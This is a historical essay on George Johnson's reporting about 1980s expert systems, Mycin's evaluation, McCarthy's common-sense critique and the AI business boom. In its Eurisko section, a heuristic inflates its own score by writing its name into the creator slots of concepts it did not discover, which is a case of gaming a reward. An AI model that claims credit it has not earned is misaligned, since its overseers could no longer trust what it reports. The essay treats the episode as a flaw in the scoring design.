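# George Johnson on expert systems and the 1980s AI business boom

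## George Johnson's reporting on artificial intelligence

George Johnson (born 1952) is an American science writer, known for a long career at The New York Times and for books on physics, memory and cancer. His second book, *Machinery of the Mind* (1986), is about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. Johnson did much of the reporting in 1984 and 1985, as companies were starting to sell expert systems. These programs give advice or make decisions in one narrow field, using rules that come from human specialists. Business magazines were excited about them and investors were putting money into them, but many of the scientists Johnson met were uneasy. The downturn in the AI business began in 1987.

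The book's first chapter opens with a scene that Johnson had already used in a magazine-length article of 13 November 1984, *Thinking About Thinking*. The scene takes place in early August 1984 at AAAI-84, the annual convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at the University of Texas in Austin. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name in the 1950s, had just finished a year as the association's president. He had told a full auditorium about his thirty-year effort to give computers common sense. Afterwards he sat in the exhibition hall, tired and only partly attentive, while a demonstrator from the software firm Inference Corporation took him through a diagram on a screen. He closed his eyes and rested his head on his clasped hands. The product was ART, the Automated Reasoning Tool, a development tool that companies could buy to build their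 own expert systems. The firm announced in its brochure that "Artificial intelligence has finally come of age."

More than 3,000 people, two thirds of whom worked outside universities, had come to Austin, compared with about 800 at the association's first conference in 1980. Johnson uses McCarthy's weariness to represent the distance between the scientists and the salesmen. In the article, McCarthy says in an interview before the conference that progress had been "slower than I'd hoped" but "perhaps not slower than I expected." Johnson tidied the scene a little for the book by leaving out when McCarthy said this, so a reader would naturally assume he said it in the exhibition hall. The quotation is the same in both versions, but the article is the safer guide to its timing.

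### The fellowship articles

Johnson was a freelance writer at the time, and he came to AI as a general reporter. His first reporting job was the police beat at the Albuquerque Journal, according to *George Johnson*, a short profile for the Templeton-Cambridge journalism fellowship. His first book, *Architects of Fear* (1984), was about conspiracy theories in American politics. A journalism fellowship from the Alicia Patterson Foundation gave him time to work on AI, and the foundation's archive holds four articles from the fellowship.

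The earliest article is probably *The Lure of Artificial Intelligence*. It is dated only 1984, but the archive runs from newest to oldest and lists it last, below an article of 13 August, so Johnson most likely wrote it before then. It is an uneven introduction to the field. The best part is about Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Johnson bought a $49.95 version for personal computers and experimented with it until he could see how it worked. Eliza looked for trigger words such as "mother", turned the typist's phrases into questions, gave stock replies when it found nothing to use, and occasionally brought up an earlier remark. It would have replied to "My wxyz has az37" as readily as to a sensible sentence.

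He was much less careful with programs he had not tried. The same article repeats, as fact, very strong claims for Caduceus, a medical program, and Prospector, a geological one. It also discusses a Japanese government plan for machines that would draw a billion logical inferences a second. Johnson calculates that a person making one inference a second would need about 30 years to retrace one second of such a machine's work, and concludes that people would have to take its longer decisions on faith. His arithmetic is right, but he assumes the machine would have enough knowledge to support a billion inferences, and supplying that knowledge was the hard part. He was warier by the time he wrote the book, in which Caduceus "was said to" and Prospector "was reported to" do what the article had stated as fact.

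The August article, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, profiles Douglas Lenat, a young Stanford researcher whose program Eurisko had designed the winning fleet in a national war-game tournament. *Thinking About Thinking*, published in November, is the only one of the four articles that is mainly about the commercial boom.

The last, *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, appeared on 13 February 1985. It is about William Woods, who in 1970 took on a problem for NASA. A geologist who wanted an answer from the agency's database of chemical analyses of moon rocks needed someone to write a Fortran program. Woods built a system called Lunar that took questions in English. One part, a grammar that Johnson compares to a maze, sorted the words of a sentence into phrases, backing up when it reached a dead end. A second part turned the sorted question into a procedure that Woods regarded as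 the question's meaning, such as finding the rocks of a certain type, looking up the aluminium in each and taking the average.

Johnson reports a success rate of about 90 percent for the 111 requests that geologists put to Lunar at a conference in January 1971. That figure includes the 12 percent that failed because of small bugs, which Woods's team soon fixed, so the program as it stood handled about 78 percent. A graduate student in psychology then needed five attempts to find a question it could handle. He began by asking for the average weight of "all your samples", but Lunar's grammar had no rule for "all your", and the database had no weights. The geologists had done well because they already knew what sort of thing to ask. Depending on that knowledge is a serious limitation for any program meant to serve nonspecialists.

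By 1985 Woods was chief scientist at Applied Expert Systems, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developing decision-making programs for banks, brokers and insurers. In a letter to colleagues he described his job as keeping the firm near the technical frontier "but not beyond the point of feasibility". Johnson gives the company a few paragraphs at the start before turning to the theory of meaning, which clearly interested him more.

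### Expert systems, Lisp and Lisp machines

Most expert systems of the period consisted largely of if-then rules, which specify that if certain conditions hold, a certain conclusion has support. Johnson gives an example from Mycin, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Under one rule, if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably got in through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" that the organism is bacteroides. Such cautious wording is typical because these rules are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which usually help but can be wrong. The conclusion of one rule can serve as a condition in another, so a computer with a few hundred rules can chain them together to get from symptoms and test results to a diagnosis.

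Newspapers of the time often described expert systems more grandly than Johnson did. The Christian Science Monitor's *An artificial-intelligence glossary* (1987) defined an expert system as a computer that "emulates the reasoning processes of human experts". Johnson's description fits the programs better. Mycin could apply the bacteroides rule, but unlike a doctor, it had no model of how blood, gut and bacteria affect one another.

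To build an expert system, someone had to get the rules from specialists. Johnson credits the term for this work, knowledge engineering, to Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did more than any other researcher to commercialise the field. A knowledge engineer interviewed doctors, geologists or financial planners, whose skill was often a loose collection of hunches they had never had to spell out, and turned what they knew into rules. The engineer then tested the program repeatedly, adding and changing rules until it worked. Development tools such as ART automated some of the routine programming, but not the interviewing.

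McCarthy admired Feigenbaum's programs but thought this way of building them ugly and limited. None of them had common sense, the everyday knowledge that a dropped glass will shatter or that people cannot walk through walls. Johnson uses birds to illustrate the difficulty. A program can deduce that sparrows fly from "All birds can fly" and "A sparrow is a bird." The deduction is wrong if the sparrow has a broken wing, so the programmer must add an exception, then others for newborn birds, birds in tiny boxes and dead birds, and no team could list them all. McCarthy had been trying since 1956 to invent a logic in which a limited set of axioms would imply the exceptions. It is unclear how many axioms this would take, since Johnson mentions up to 100,000 rules in the article and about ten thousand in the book, without explaining the change.

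Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp (short for "list processing"), which McCarthy invented for the purpose at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. Many other languages required a programmer to set aside a fixed amount of memory before the program ran. Lisp allocated and freed memory during the run, which suited researchers who could not predict what their programs would do. A Lisp program also had the same written form as the data it worked on, words inside parentheses, so one program could read, write or change another, or even itself. Johnson leaps from this to the possibility of software "aware of its own existence", but a program can edit its own text without being aware of anything.

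Lisp was slow because computers had to do a great deal of translating to turn it into the 1s and 0s of machine language. A large AI program could run annoyingly slowly on a university mainframe, which many people shared. In 1973 a group of programmers at MIT began to design a personal computer with hardware suited to Lisp, and by Johnson's account these Lisp machines left the laboratory in 1978. They had less raw computing power than a mainframe, but AI programs were easier to write on them and ran faster. Their makers sold to universities first and hoped for a much larger market among corporations that wanted expert systems.

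### The book and its reception

Times Books published *Machinery of the Mind* in September 1986. A paperback from Microsoft's publishing arm followed a year later, and there were Italian and Japanese editions. Very little of the book seems to be about business. Its contents page lists fifteen chapters, and most of the titles point to abilities of the mind, such as language, planning and seeing, learning, memory, discovery, and the arts. Only "The State of the Art", the chapter that opens in Austin, and "The Scientists and the Engineers" suggest the commercial side, and together they take up 44 of roughly 300 pages. The second title echoes a phrase from the first chapter, where Johnson describes a quarrel between researchers who wanted rigorous theories and those who wanted programs that worked soon.

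In the prologue, Johnson asks the reader to go through an ordinary day as if he or she were a computer. Going back upstairs for an umbrella becomes a calculation, with 9 points for the chance of rain against 8 for the chance of missing the subway. The reader then plays a doctor whose patient has stomach pains, and the diagnosis breaks down into thousands of small decisions, each with a number to show how likely it is. This is close to how an expert system worked, but Johnson uses it to ask whether thought in general can be broken down in the same way. Near the end of the first chapter, he explains that AI was appealing because it offered a chance "to observe, firsthand, a science in the making", whereas historians see a science in retrospect.

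That interest shaped his choice of sources. Nearly everyone Johnson quotes in the first chapter is a researcher, though several had founded or joined companies. The only testimonial from the customer's side comes from a promotional film for the company that sold the system. The chapter includes salaries, investments and market forecasts, but no figures for how much an expert system cost or saved a buyer. Johnson's reporting is good evidence of what AI researchers thought about the boom as it happened, but much weaker evidence of whether the products were worth their cost.

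Reviewers liked *Machinery of the Mind*, mostly as a survey of the science. Kirkus Reviews called Johnson "a first-rate guide" and ranked the book with Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, which it considered a classic. Kirkus opened its review by calling AI a growth industry but never mentioned expert systems. Publishers Weekly, which listed the book as *Machinery of Mind* (1986), found it "clear, comprehensive and provocative" and also "necessarily inconclusive".

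Johnson quotes further praise on his website, which he selected himself. Lee Dembart of the Los Angeles Times called the book solid and honest, and Jerry Pournelle and Barbara Clifford, in The Washington Post, thought it was the best general survey they had come across. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, praised it for showing how easily "hype and slick demos" mislead people. Hofstadter was not a disinterested reader, because he appears in the first chapter complaining about the exhibition hall in Austin.

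Time magazine drew on the book for a caution about the science in *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article on how AI had suddenly begun to produce results and succeed commercially. The article closes with a story from Johnson about a Chinese student who lost faith in the field. The student imagined a modern American asking an ancient Greek to build a television and explaining only that it projects images over long distances. The Greek might set up a long line of mirrors across the countryside and believe the job was done. Time concluded from the story that electronic copies of people might be centuries away, if they ever came.

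### Newspaper work after the book

Johnson went on to The New York Times, and Kirkus Reviews described him as an editor there when it reviewed his next book in 1990. That book was about memory, which he had also covered in an August 1987 cover story for the paper's magazine. In these years he wrote about AI in book reviews. In December 1989 he reviewed Jeremy Campbell's *The Improbable Machine* for the Times under the headline "Casting Their Neural Nets". According to the Los Angeles Times review, *Contrasting Logic and Natural Intelligence*, Campbell argued that people do not think by logic and that attempts to make logical machines think had therefore failed. In the summer of 1990 the magazine The Sciences published Johnson's review of *The Emperor's New Mind*, in which the physicist Roger Penrose argues against the idea that the mind is a computer. Judging by their titles, none of Johnson's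 newspaper pieces from 1986 to 1990 is about expert systems. His account of that business is in the fellowship articles and the earlier book.

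## Mycin, Caduceus and Prospector: claims and results

Johnson relies mostly on three research programs to describe what expert systems could do. Mycin, from Stanford, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Caduceus, from the University of Pittsburgh, made diagnoses across all of internal medicine. Prospector, from the research corporation SRI International, helped geologists look for minerals. All three were famous by 1984, but the evidence for Mycin was much better than the evidence for the other two.

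### How Mycin weighed evidence

The bacteroides rule that Johnson prints appears in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) as an example of how Mycin stored what specialists had told its builders. Johnson copies the English translation provided for human readers but omits the number .7 after the words "suggestive evidence". Mycin used that number in its calculations.

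The number is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) defines as a degree of belief between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means the evidence has ruled it out, and 0 means there is either no evidence or an even balance. The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its strength, and a doctor using the program could attach a number to any answer he or she was unsure of.

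To apply a rule, Mycin multiplied the certainty of the rule's weakest condition by the strength of the rule. Suppose a rule for bacteroides has a strength of 0.7, and the doctor is sure that the patient has a primary infection of the blood and that the culture came from a sterile site, but is only 0.8 certain that the gut was the point of entry. The rule then supports bacteroides with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A second condition at 0.8 would not have changed the result, although two doubtful conditions are usually less likely to hold together than one. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or less, Mycin skipped the rule.

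Several rules often supported the same conclusion. If one rule gave it a certainty of *a* and another gave it *b*, Mycin combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so each new piece of evidence closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. The order of the rules didn't affect the result. For example, if a hypothetical second rule gave bacteroides 0.4, the total would rise from 0.56 to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

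Mycin worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the rules' conditions. If it lacked the information to check a condition, it tried other rules that could supply it, and prompted the doctor if those failed. For laboratory results and similar data, it prompted the doctor before trying the rules. It normally ran all the relevant rules instead of stopping at the first plausible answer, because its designers thought medicine called for caution.

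Davis and his co-authors print parts of a consultation about Fred Smith, a 55-year-old patient with a blood infection. The doctor names the gut as the suspected point of entry, with a certainty of 6, presumably out of 10. With that answer, the bacteroides rule contributes only 0.42. Bacteroides still appears among the six organisms that Mycin lists as possible causes, and this fairly weak suspicion is enough to add a second drug. Mycin's first recommendation is gentamicin for the other five organisms and clindamycin for bacteroides alone.

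In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Mycin's developers describe several flaws in the method. Weak evidence added up too quickly. Ten rules that each gave a conclusion 0.3 would together bring it to 0.97. A specialist who believed that any one of three findings suggested a disease had to write three rules. If a patient had all three findings, Mycin counted each one, perhaps giving the disease far more weight than the specialist intended.

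Contrary evidence caused a worse problem. Eight or nine good rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, but the original method subtracted the strength of any opposing rule. A single opposing rule at 0.8 left 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold, which cancelled all the others. In about 1977 the developers changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller value, which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

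It was also unclear what Mycin's certainty factors meant. Rule writers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often deadly and resistant to common antibiotics, because missing it would be dangerous. A certainty factor could therefore mix the probability of an infection with the danger of overlooking it. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining the numbers. Shortliffe, who had designed the scheme, later came to favour belief networks, which do a similar job but follow the rules of probability. He and Heckerman recommend them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. Mycin's developers had considered a sounder model as early as 1976. They never put it into the program, partly for lack of time but mainly because Mycin was already giving good advice.

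### The blinded test of Mycin

The best evidence that Mycin gave good advice is *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident, a medical student and Mycin each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summary. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

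Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They could rate each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
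|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. Mycin led the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a margin to show that it was better, but the result does show that it could perform comparably to specialists on this task. The blinding makes it hard to attribute this to the judges' attitudes to computers. Mycin also prescribed drugs sparingly. The patients' own doctors had prescribed two or three antimicrobial drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where Mycin did not get most of the judges' approval, it had prescribed penicillin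 alone, and many of them wanted a combination or different drugs.

Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and his co-authors acknowledge, and everyone worked from summaries prepared by someone else. On a ward, a doctor would have had to notice the important findings and enter them. The test also covered meningitis, whereas the rule Johnson prints concerns blood infections. An earlier evaluation of Mycin's advice on blood infections had encouraging results, but it was unblinded, and the specialists disagreed among themselves about the best treatment.

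Although Mycin gave good advice, nobody had put it into regular use, McCarthy reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983). He had asked specialists whether it would be all right to sell Mycin to doctors on cassettes for their microcomputers. Some said yes, if it could be kept up to date. It had no information about the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, for instance, because scientists came to understand it only after Mycin was finished. Others thought Mycin was nowhere near ready, because it gave no warning when a case was beyond its abilities. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the New England Journal of Medicine, found that few if any programs of this kind had an active role as consultants to physicians.

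### Caduceus, Prospector and Johnson's change of mind

Johnson's early article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *The Lure of Artificial Intelligence*, says that Caduceus could already solve most of the diagnostic problems that the New England Journal of Medicine presented each month. It also says that Prospector had discovered a major copper deposit in British Columbia and a molybdenum deposit in Washington State, both worth several million dollars and both overlooked by human specialists. Johnson gives no source for these claims. He is a little more careful about the claim that Caduceus contained 80 percent of the knowledge in internal medicine, calling the figure an estimate and remarking that the same could be said of a good medical school library.

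In the more guarded 1986 chapter, Johnson complains that the journalists and publicists behind such claims "rarely emphasized how superficial was the intelligence involved". The complaint is fair, but he does not mention that he had been one of those journalists.

Johnson's doubts began well before the book. His November 1984 article calls the intelligence of expert systems "fairly superficial" and prints the Mycin rule to show why. It omits Caduceus and mentions Prospector only to point out what it lacked. The change therefore came within 1984, possibly because of the researchers he met around the time of the Austin convention. Adding "was reported to" made the claims safer to print, but nothing in the chapter suggests he checked them.

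At least one of the claims needed correcting. Processed World's *Mind Games*, a hostile article about the AI business, quotes a Fortune story in which the magazine retreated from some of its earlier enthusiasm. According to Fortune, people had discovered the molybdenum first, and Prospector "later found more ore". Finding more ore at a known site is useful, but it is not the same as finding a deposit that geologists had missed. The Fortune story appeared at least a year before Johnson's book, apparently in August 1984, yet the book still says the specialists overlooked the molybdenum. The quoted correction does not mention the copper.

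The claims for Caduceus are harder to check. There is no agreed way to measure the knowledge in internal medicine, so the figure of 80 percent means little. The claim about the journal's cases is at least testable. In *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported a similar test of Internist-I, the predecessor of Caduceus, on 19 published diagnostic exercises from Massachusetts General Hospital. They described the program as experimental and set out to document its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Nineteen exercises are a narrow basis for generalizing about what a program could solve month after month.

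Internist-I was still ambitious because it had to choose among diseases from across internal medicine, while Mycin dealt with a few kinds of infection. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Jack Myers recalls that Harry Pople wrote the first versions to imitate how Myers himself made diagnoses, and that people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box".

### The dispute over common sense

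Johnson objects that Mycin had no model of the body, and he criticizes the other two programs on similar grounds. Caduceus contained more sophisticated knowledge than Mycin, he writes, but nothing about blood flowing through arteries and veins. Prospector had rules for identifying rock formations but no concept of sedimentation.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes a similar point in more technical terms. It argues that the links between findings and diagnoses in such programs are condensed from underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. The bacteroides rule, for example, makes sense because bacteroides normally live in the gut and can escape into the blood, but the rule does not include that explanation. A programmer has to learn it from somewhere else to change the rule safely.

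The Mycin test suggests that a program could do without such a model as long as it stayed within its specialty. In his 1983 lecture, McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits. If a doctor told Mycin that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before the course ended.

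McCarthy traced the problem to what Mycin could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It could recommend penicillin but could not answer a question about what might happen to a patient who took it. A real physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, and McCarthy thought Mycin did reasonably well provided that its user had common sense and understood its limitations. Chess programs had no common sense and did not need any, but he claimed that many other important applications would need it.

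McCarthy also doubted that if-then rules were the right form for everyday knowledge. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain a silence. A rule like Mycin's ties a fact to one procedure, so each use might need its own rule.

McCarthy's alternative was a new kind of logic. In ordinary logic, adding information never cancels a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it often does. Someone who learns that McCarthy has a car may decide to ask him for a ride, drop the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired, and return to it on hearing that the car will be ready in half an hour. With McCarthy's method, which he called circumscription, a program assumes that a property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. If the program is told that birds and aeroplanes can fly but is told nothing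 about camels, it concludes that camels cannot fly.

Circumscription also deals with Johnson's problem of the bird that cannot fly. A programmer can state that birds fly, list penguins and ostriches as exceptions, and add more later without rewriting the original statement. Johnson makes this sound more ambitious than it is when he compares McCarthy's axioms to grammar, spelling and the alphabet, in which all of literature is implicit. In the lecture, McCarthy promises only that people could keep adding exceptions without starting again. He also says that formalizing common sense had proved very difficult and that far too few scientists were working on it.

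Johnson describes Feigenbaum and his fellow knowledge engineers as having little interest in a rigorous logic or in programs that knew about everything. Feigenbaum had suggested giving programs common sense by compiling millions of if-then rules, which McCarthy thought missed the subtlety of the problem. On narrow tasks the evidence favoured Feigenbaum, since Mycin had matched specialists with a few hundred rules and a mathematically dubious way of combining them. Mycin's results did not show that adding more rules of the same kind would produce common sense.

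### Eurisko and the search for rules

Douglas Lenat hoped that a program could find its own rules and spare people much of the work of writing them. His first attempt, the Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, such as looking for examples of a new concept. It discovered addition, multiplication and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile ideas fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat concluded that the heuristics he had written for sets were poorly suited to numbers.

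Eurisko was meant to solve this by improving its heuristics as it ran. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a box with labelled slots, so that one heuristic could modify another. The Worth slot held a score of up to 1,000, and the My Creator slot held the name of the person or heuristic that created the concept. For the war game that made it famous, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles. When battles showed how easily armour could stop energy guns, it lowered the guns' Worth from 500 to 100. Lenat read the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "mind of its own" in the title of Johnson's article.

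During one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising. Johnson explains that it searched for the most valuable new concepts and wrote its own name in their My Creator slots. He ends his article by saying that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". It had discovered nothing. The fault was in Eurisko's scoring, which evidently rewarded a heuristic for any concept that carried its name, whether or not it had discovered that concept.

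Lenat soon turned to entering knowledge directly. At the Austin convention he announced that he was leaving Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium funded by computer companies. There he began Cyc, a plan to spend a decade building a large store of facts about the everyday world. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote McCarthy on brittleness and argue that programs meant to learn for themselves had trouble growing because they started with too little knowledge. People would enter the knowledge, and the program would help by drawing analogies. For example, when someone was adding rules about treating an infection, it could copy a rule about enemy soldiers from its existing rules about war and substitute bacteria.

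Lenat's plan resembled the "marathon, federally funded commonsense programming project" that Johnson dismisses in the 1986 book, except that corporations funded it. Lenat was relying on general knowledge and analogy to avoid listing every case. Today's language models learn most of their everyday knowledge from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

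## Teknowledge and the other companies selling expert systems

Expert systems lacked common sense, but companies still wanted them for narrow jobs. By about 1980, such companies were calling Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford several times a week. He told Johnson that the callers asked whether they could send someone to his laboratory for a year, whether he would do a project for them, and whether he had software they could have. He refused the visitors and took on projects only if they involved basic research. But he did have software, some in the public domain and some available under licence from Stanford. As the calls kept coming, he thought, "This sounds like a company."

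Johnson writes that Feigenbaum and several colleagues founded IntelliGenetics, later IntelliCorp, in 1980 and Teknowledge in 1981 to offer training, consulting and software to people who wanted expert systems. This describes Teknowledge fairly but simplifies the history of IntelliGenetics. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis that draws on press reports and more than twenty interviews, Phillips (1999) traces the company to Molgen, a Stanford program for analysing DNA. So many outside researchers were using Molgen that they strained the department's computer, and Feigenbaum and three colleagues started IntelliGenetics to sell biologists access to this kind of software. The market turned out to be small, and the company did not introduce a tool for developing expert systems, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE), until the end of 1983.

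Feigenbaum told Johnson that venture capitalists had favoured biotechnology in 1980 and 1981 and now favoured AI. His own company also shifted from biotechnology to AI. It raised $9 million when it went public in December 1983 as a maker of AI programs "for biotechnology and other applications", and changed its name to IntelliCorp the following summer. In 1986 it sold most of the biology business to the oil company Amoco.

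Teknowledge had twenty founders, including Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat. They hired an outside chief executive, Lee Hecht, who had founded several cash management companies and a motion picture company. Phillips reports that General Motors bought 11 percent of Teknowledge for $3 million in 1984, which agrees with Johnson's "more than one tenth" and implies that the whole company was worth about $27 million. When Teknowledge went public in March 1986, its shares cost $13 each, or 81 times annualised operating earnings, because investors expected its tiny profits to grow.

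Business Week estimated in 1984 that there were forty AI companies. People in the industry nicknamed four of the main sellers of development tools the Gang of Four, after the Chinese political faction. Phillips gives these figures for them:

| Company | Founded | Main development tool | Funding by 1986 | Major investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | ART | $15 million | Lockheed, Ford |
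| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE | $29 million | Public shareholders |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | S.1 | $17 million | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft | $11 million | Digital Equipment, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

### What the companies sold

One of Teknowledge's first customers was the French oil company Elf Aquitaine. Few people knew how to retrieve a broken drill bit from a well, and their advice was expensive. Feigenbaum and his associates helped Elf design a program that used what they had learned from these specialists to give similar advice. One specialist said in a Teknowledge promotional film that the program "thinks like I do on my best days every day," but Johnson does not report how many drill bits it helped to recover.

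Oil companies were among the earliest large investors in AI. Schlumberger, a multinational that served the industry, began looking into expert systems for oil and gas exploration in the mid-1970s. It set up a major AI laboratory in California after buying the electronics firm Fairchild in 1979. Feigenbaum considered this excellent publicity for the field.

IntelliCorp charged about $60,000 for its development tool KEE, while Teknowledge charged $12,000 for M.1, a simpler tool that ran on personal computers. Teknowledge also sold S.1, a more powerful tool for workstations, but it was incompatible with M.1, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the whole system.

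In practice, customers were often paying for people's time. Phillips reports that in the last six months of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. At the Carnegie Group, custom work accounted for 90 percent of revenue in 1986. This was a problem for companies with such high share prices, because a firm needs more consultants to sell more consulting, while selling another copy of a program costs very little.

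Teknowledge also had trouble showing customers what its software was for. Salespeople it had hired straight from business school demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who had helped Teknowledge raise money recalls that the program had about 40 rules. When the analyst suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge said it lacked the resources. According to Time, young enthusiasts in the industry too often sold flashy systems to equally enthusiastic people in corporate research departments, who built prototypes that did not solve any business problem.

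Phillips writes that the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI, and argues that this created an artificial market for development tools. If so, some early sales were poor evidence that ordinary businesses wanted the products.

### The rival makers of Lisp machines

Many of the tools required special hardware. KEE originally ran on Lisp machines from Symbolics and Xerox, so a customer without one might have to spend another $100,000 or so.

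The MIT programmers who had developed the Lisp machine split into two companies in 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. (LMI). Johnson mentions the rivalry without explaining it. By Phillips's account, much of the disagreement was about money. Richard Greenblatt wanted LMI to grow by reinvesting its profits, while Russell Noftsker and his colleagues at Symbolics took venture capital early. LMI built its machines by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. It then accepted outside investors, including Texas Instruments, which bought a quarter of the company. Texas Instruments soon tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and became a competitor.

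Symbolics did much better. It built between 1,000 and 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, and in 1986 it had 58 percent of a $200 million market, compared with 13 percent for LMI. But it was not well run. In 1984 customers stopped ordering the 3600 because they were waiting for its successor. Phillips reports that Symbolics shipped the new machines before they worked so it could record the sales, then fixed them.

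### Brochures and forecasts

Some of the advertising at the Austin convention went far beyond what the products could do. The makers of TIMM, The Intelligent Machine Model, announced, "We've built a better brain," and pointed out that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement." An expert system with a few hundred rules was not a better brain. Inference, which sold ART, promised a way to program the "concepts, facts, and beliefs" of human experts, but ART had no rules about any subject until a customer supplied them.

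Johnson describes IBM, Xerox, Texas Instruments and Digital Equipment as more conservative in their claims, although he doesn't quote their brochures for comparison. These companies had other products to sell, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a start-up with one product and investors who expected rapid growth.

Feigenbaum's own optimism was about the market. On a blackboard he liked to draw an "exploding universe of applications", in which computing spread outward from the scientists and engineers of 1950 into more and more of everyday life. He put Teknowledge and IntelliCorp at the outer edge. He also cited a Denver research firm's forecast that AI software would become a $1.5 billion-a-year business. The online copy of Johnson's chapter prints the forecast year as "iwo", which is probably a scanner's misreading of 1990.

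Feigenbaum divided the forecast among ten companies and got $150 million a year for each, which he found "very heartening". This left little for the large computer makers, several of which already had AI research divisions. The estimate was also far too high for his own companies. IntelliCorp's revenue in 1989, its last profitable year, was $22 million.

### The dispute over talent

Universities were producing only 25 to 30 new PhDs in AI each year, according to Daniel Bobrow, who edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He told Johnson that Bell Labs and IBM would each hire them all if they could, and asked, "So who will go to the universities?" He added that some people described this as "eating our own seed corn". Marvin Minsky of MIT estimated that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work.

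Feigenbaum agreed that companies were using money "simply to buy people". A knowledge engineer who had built a couple of systems counted as senior and could get an offer of $70,000 to $90,000 a year, or up to $100,000 for leading a group.

Companies tried to recruit Richard Granger, who ran a small AI programme at the University of California at Irvine. He had entered graduate school in the mid-1970s, choosing what he thought was an ivory tower over business school. By 1984 he was earning more from consulting than he thought he would have earned with a business degree. One company offered to double his salary, and he told Johnson that he "spent a very bad weekend" before turning the offer down. He stayed at the university partly because he could go on consulting. He thought that a "scary amount" of good researchers were now working on problems such as finding oil.

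Feigenbaum believed the shortage was temporary. More students were enrolling, and development tools would let companies build expert systems without PhDs, breaking the monopoly of "an arcane, esoteric priesthood". His companies sold the tools, so he had an obvious interest in this argument.

The early results were not encouraging. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships to teach customers to use KEE, but Phillips found that IntelliCorp's engineers had built or closely helped build most of the successful systems. Simpler tools came closer to fulfilling Feigenbaum's prediction. A few years later, the chemical company Du Pont told Time it had 200 systems in use and credited cheaper technology that ran on personal computers. So few AI PhDs graduated each year that Du Pont is very unlikely to have relied on them for all 200.

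That did not answer Bobrow's worry about who would do the research. Buchanan, one of Feigenbaum's Stanford colleagues, shared it. In *Expert systems* (1986), he warned that there might be less AI research as academic laboratories supplied people to industry, unless researchers also experimented with the commercial systems and analysed them.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

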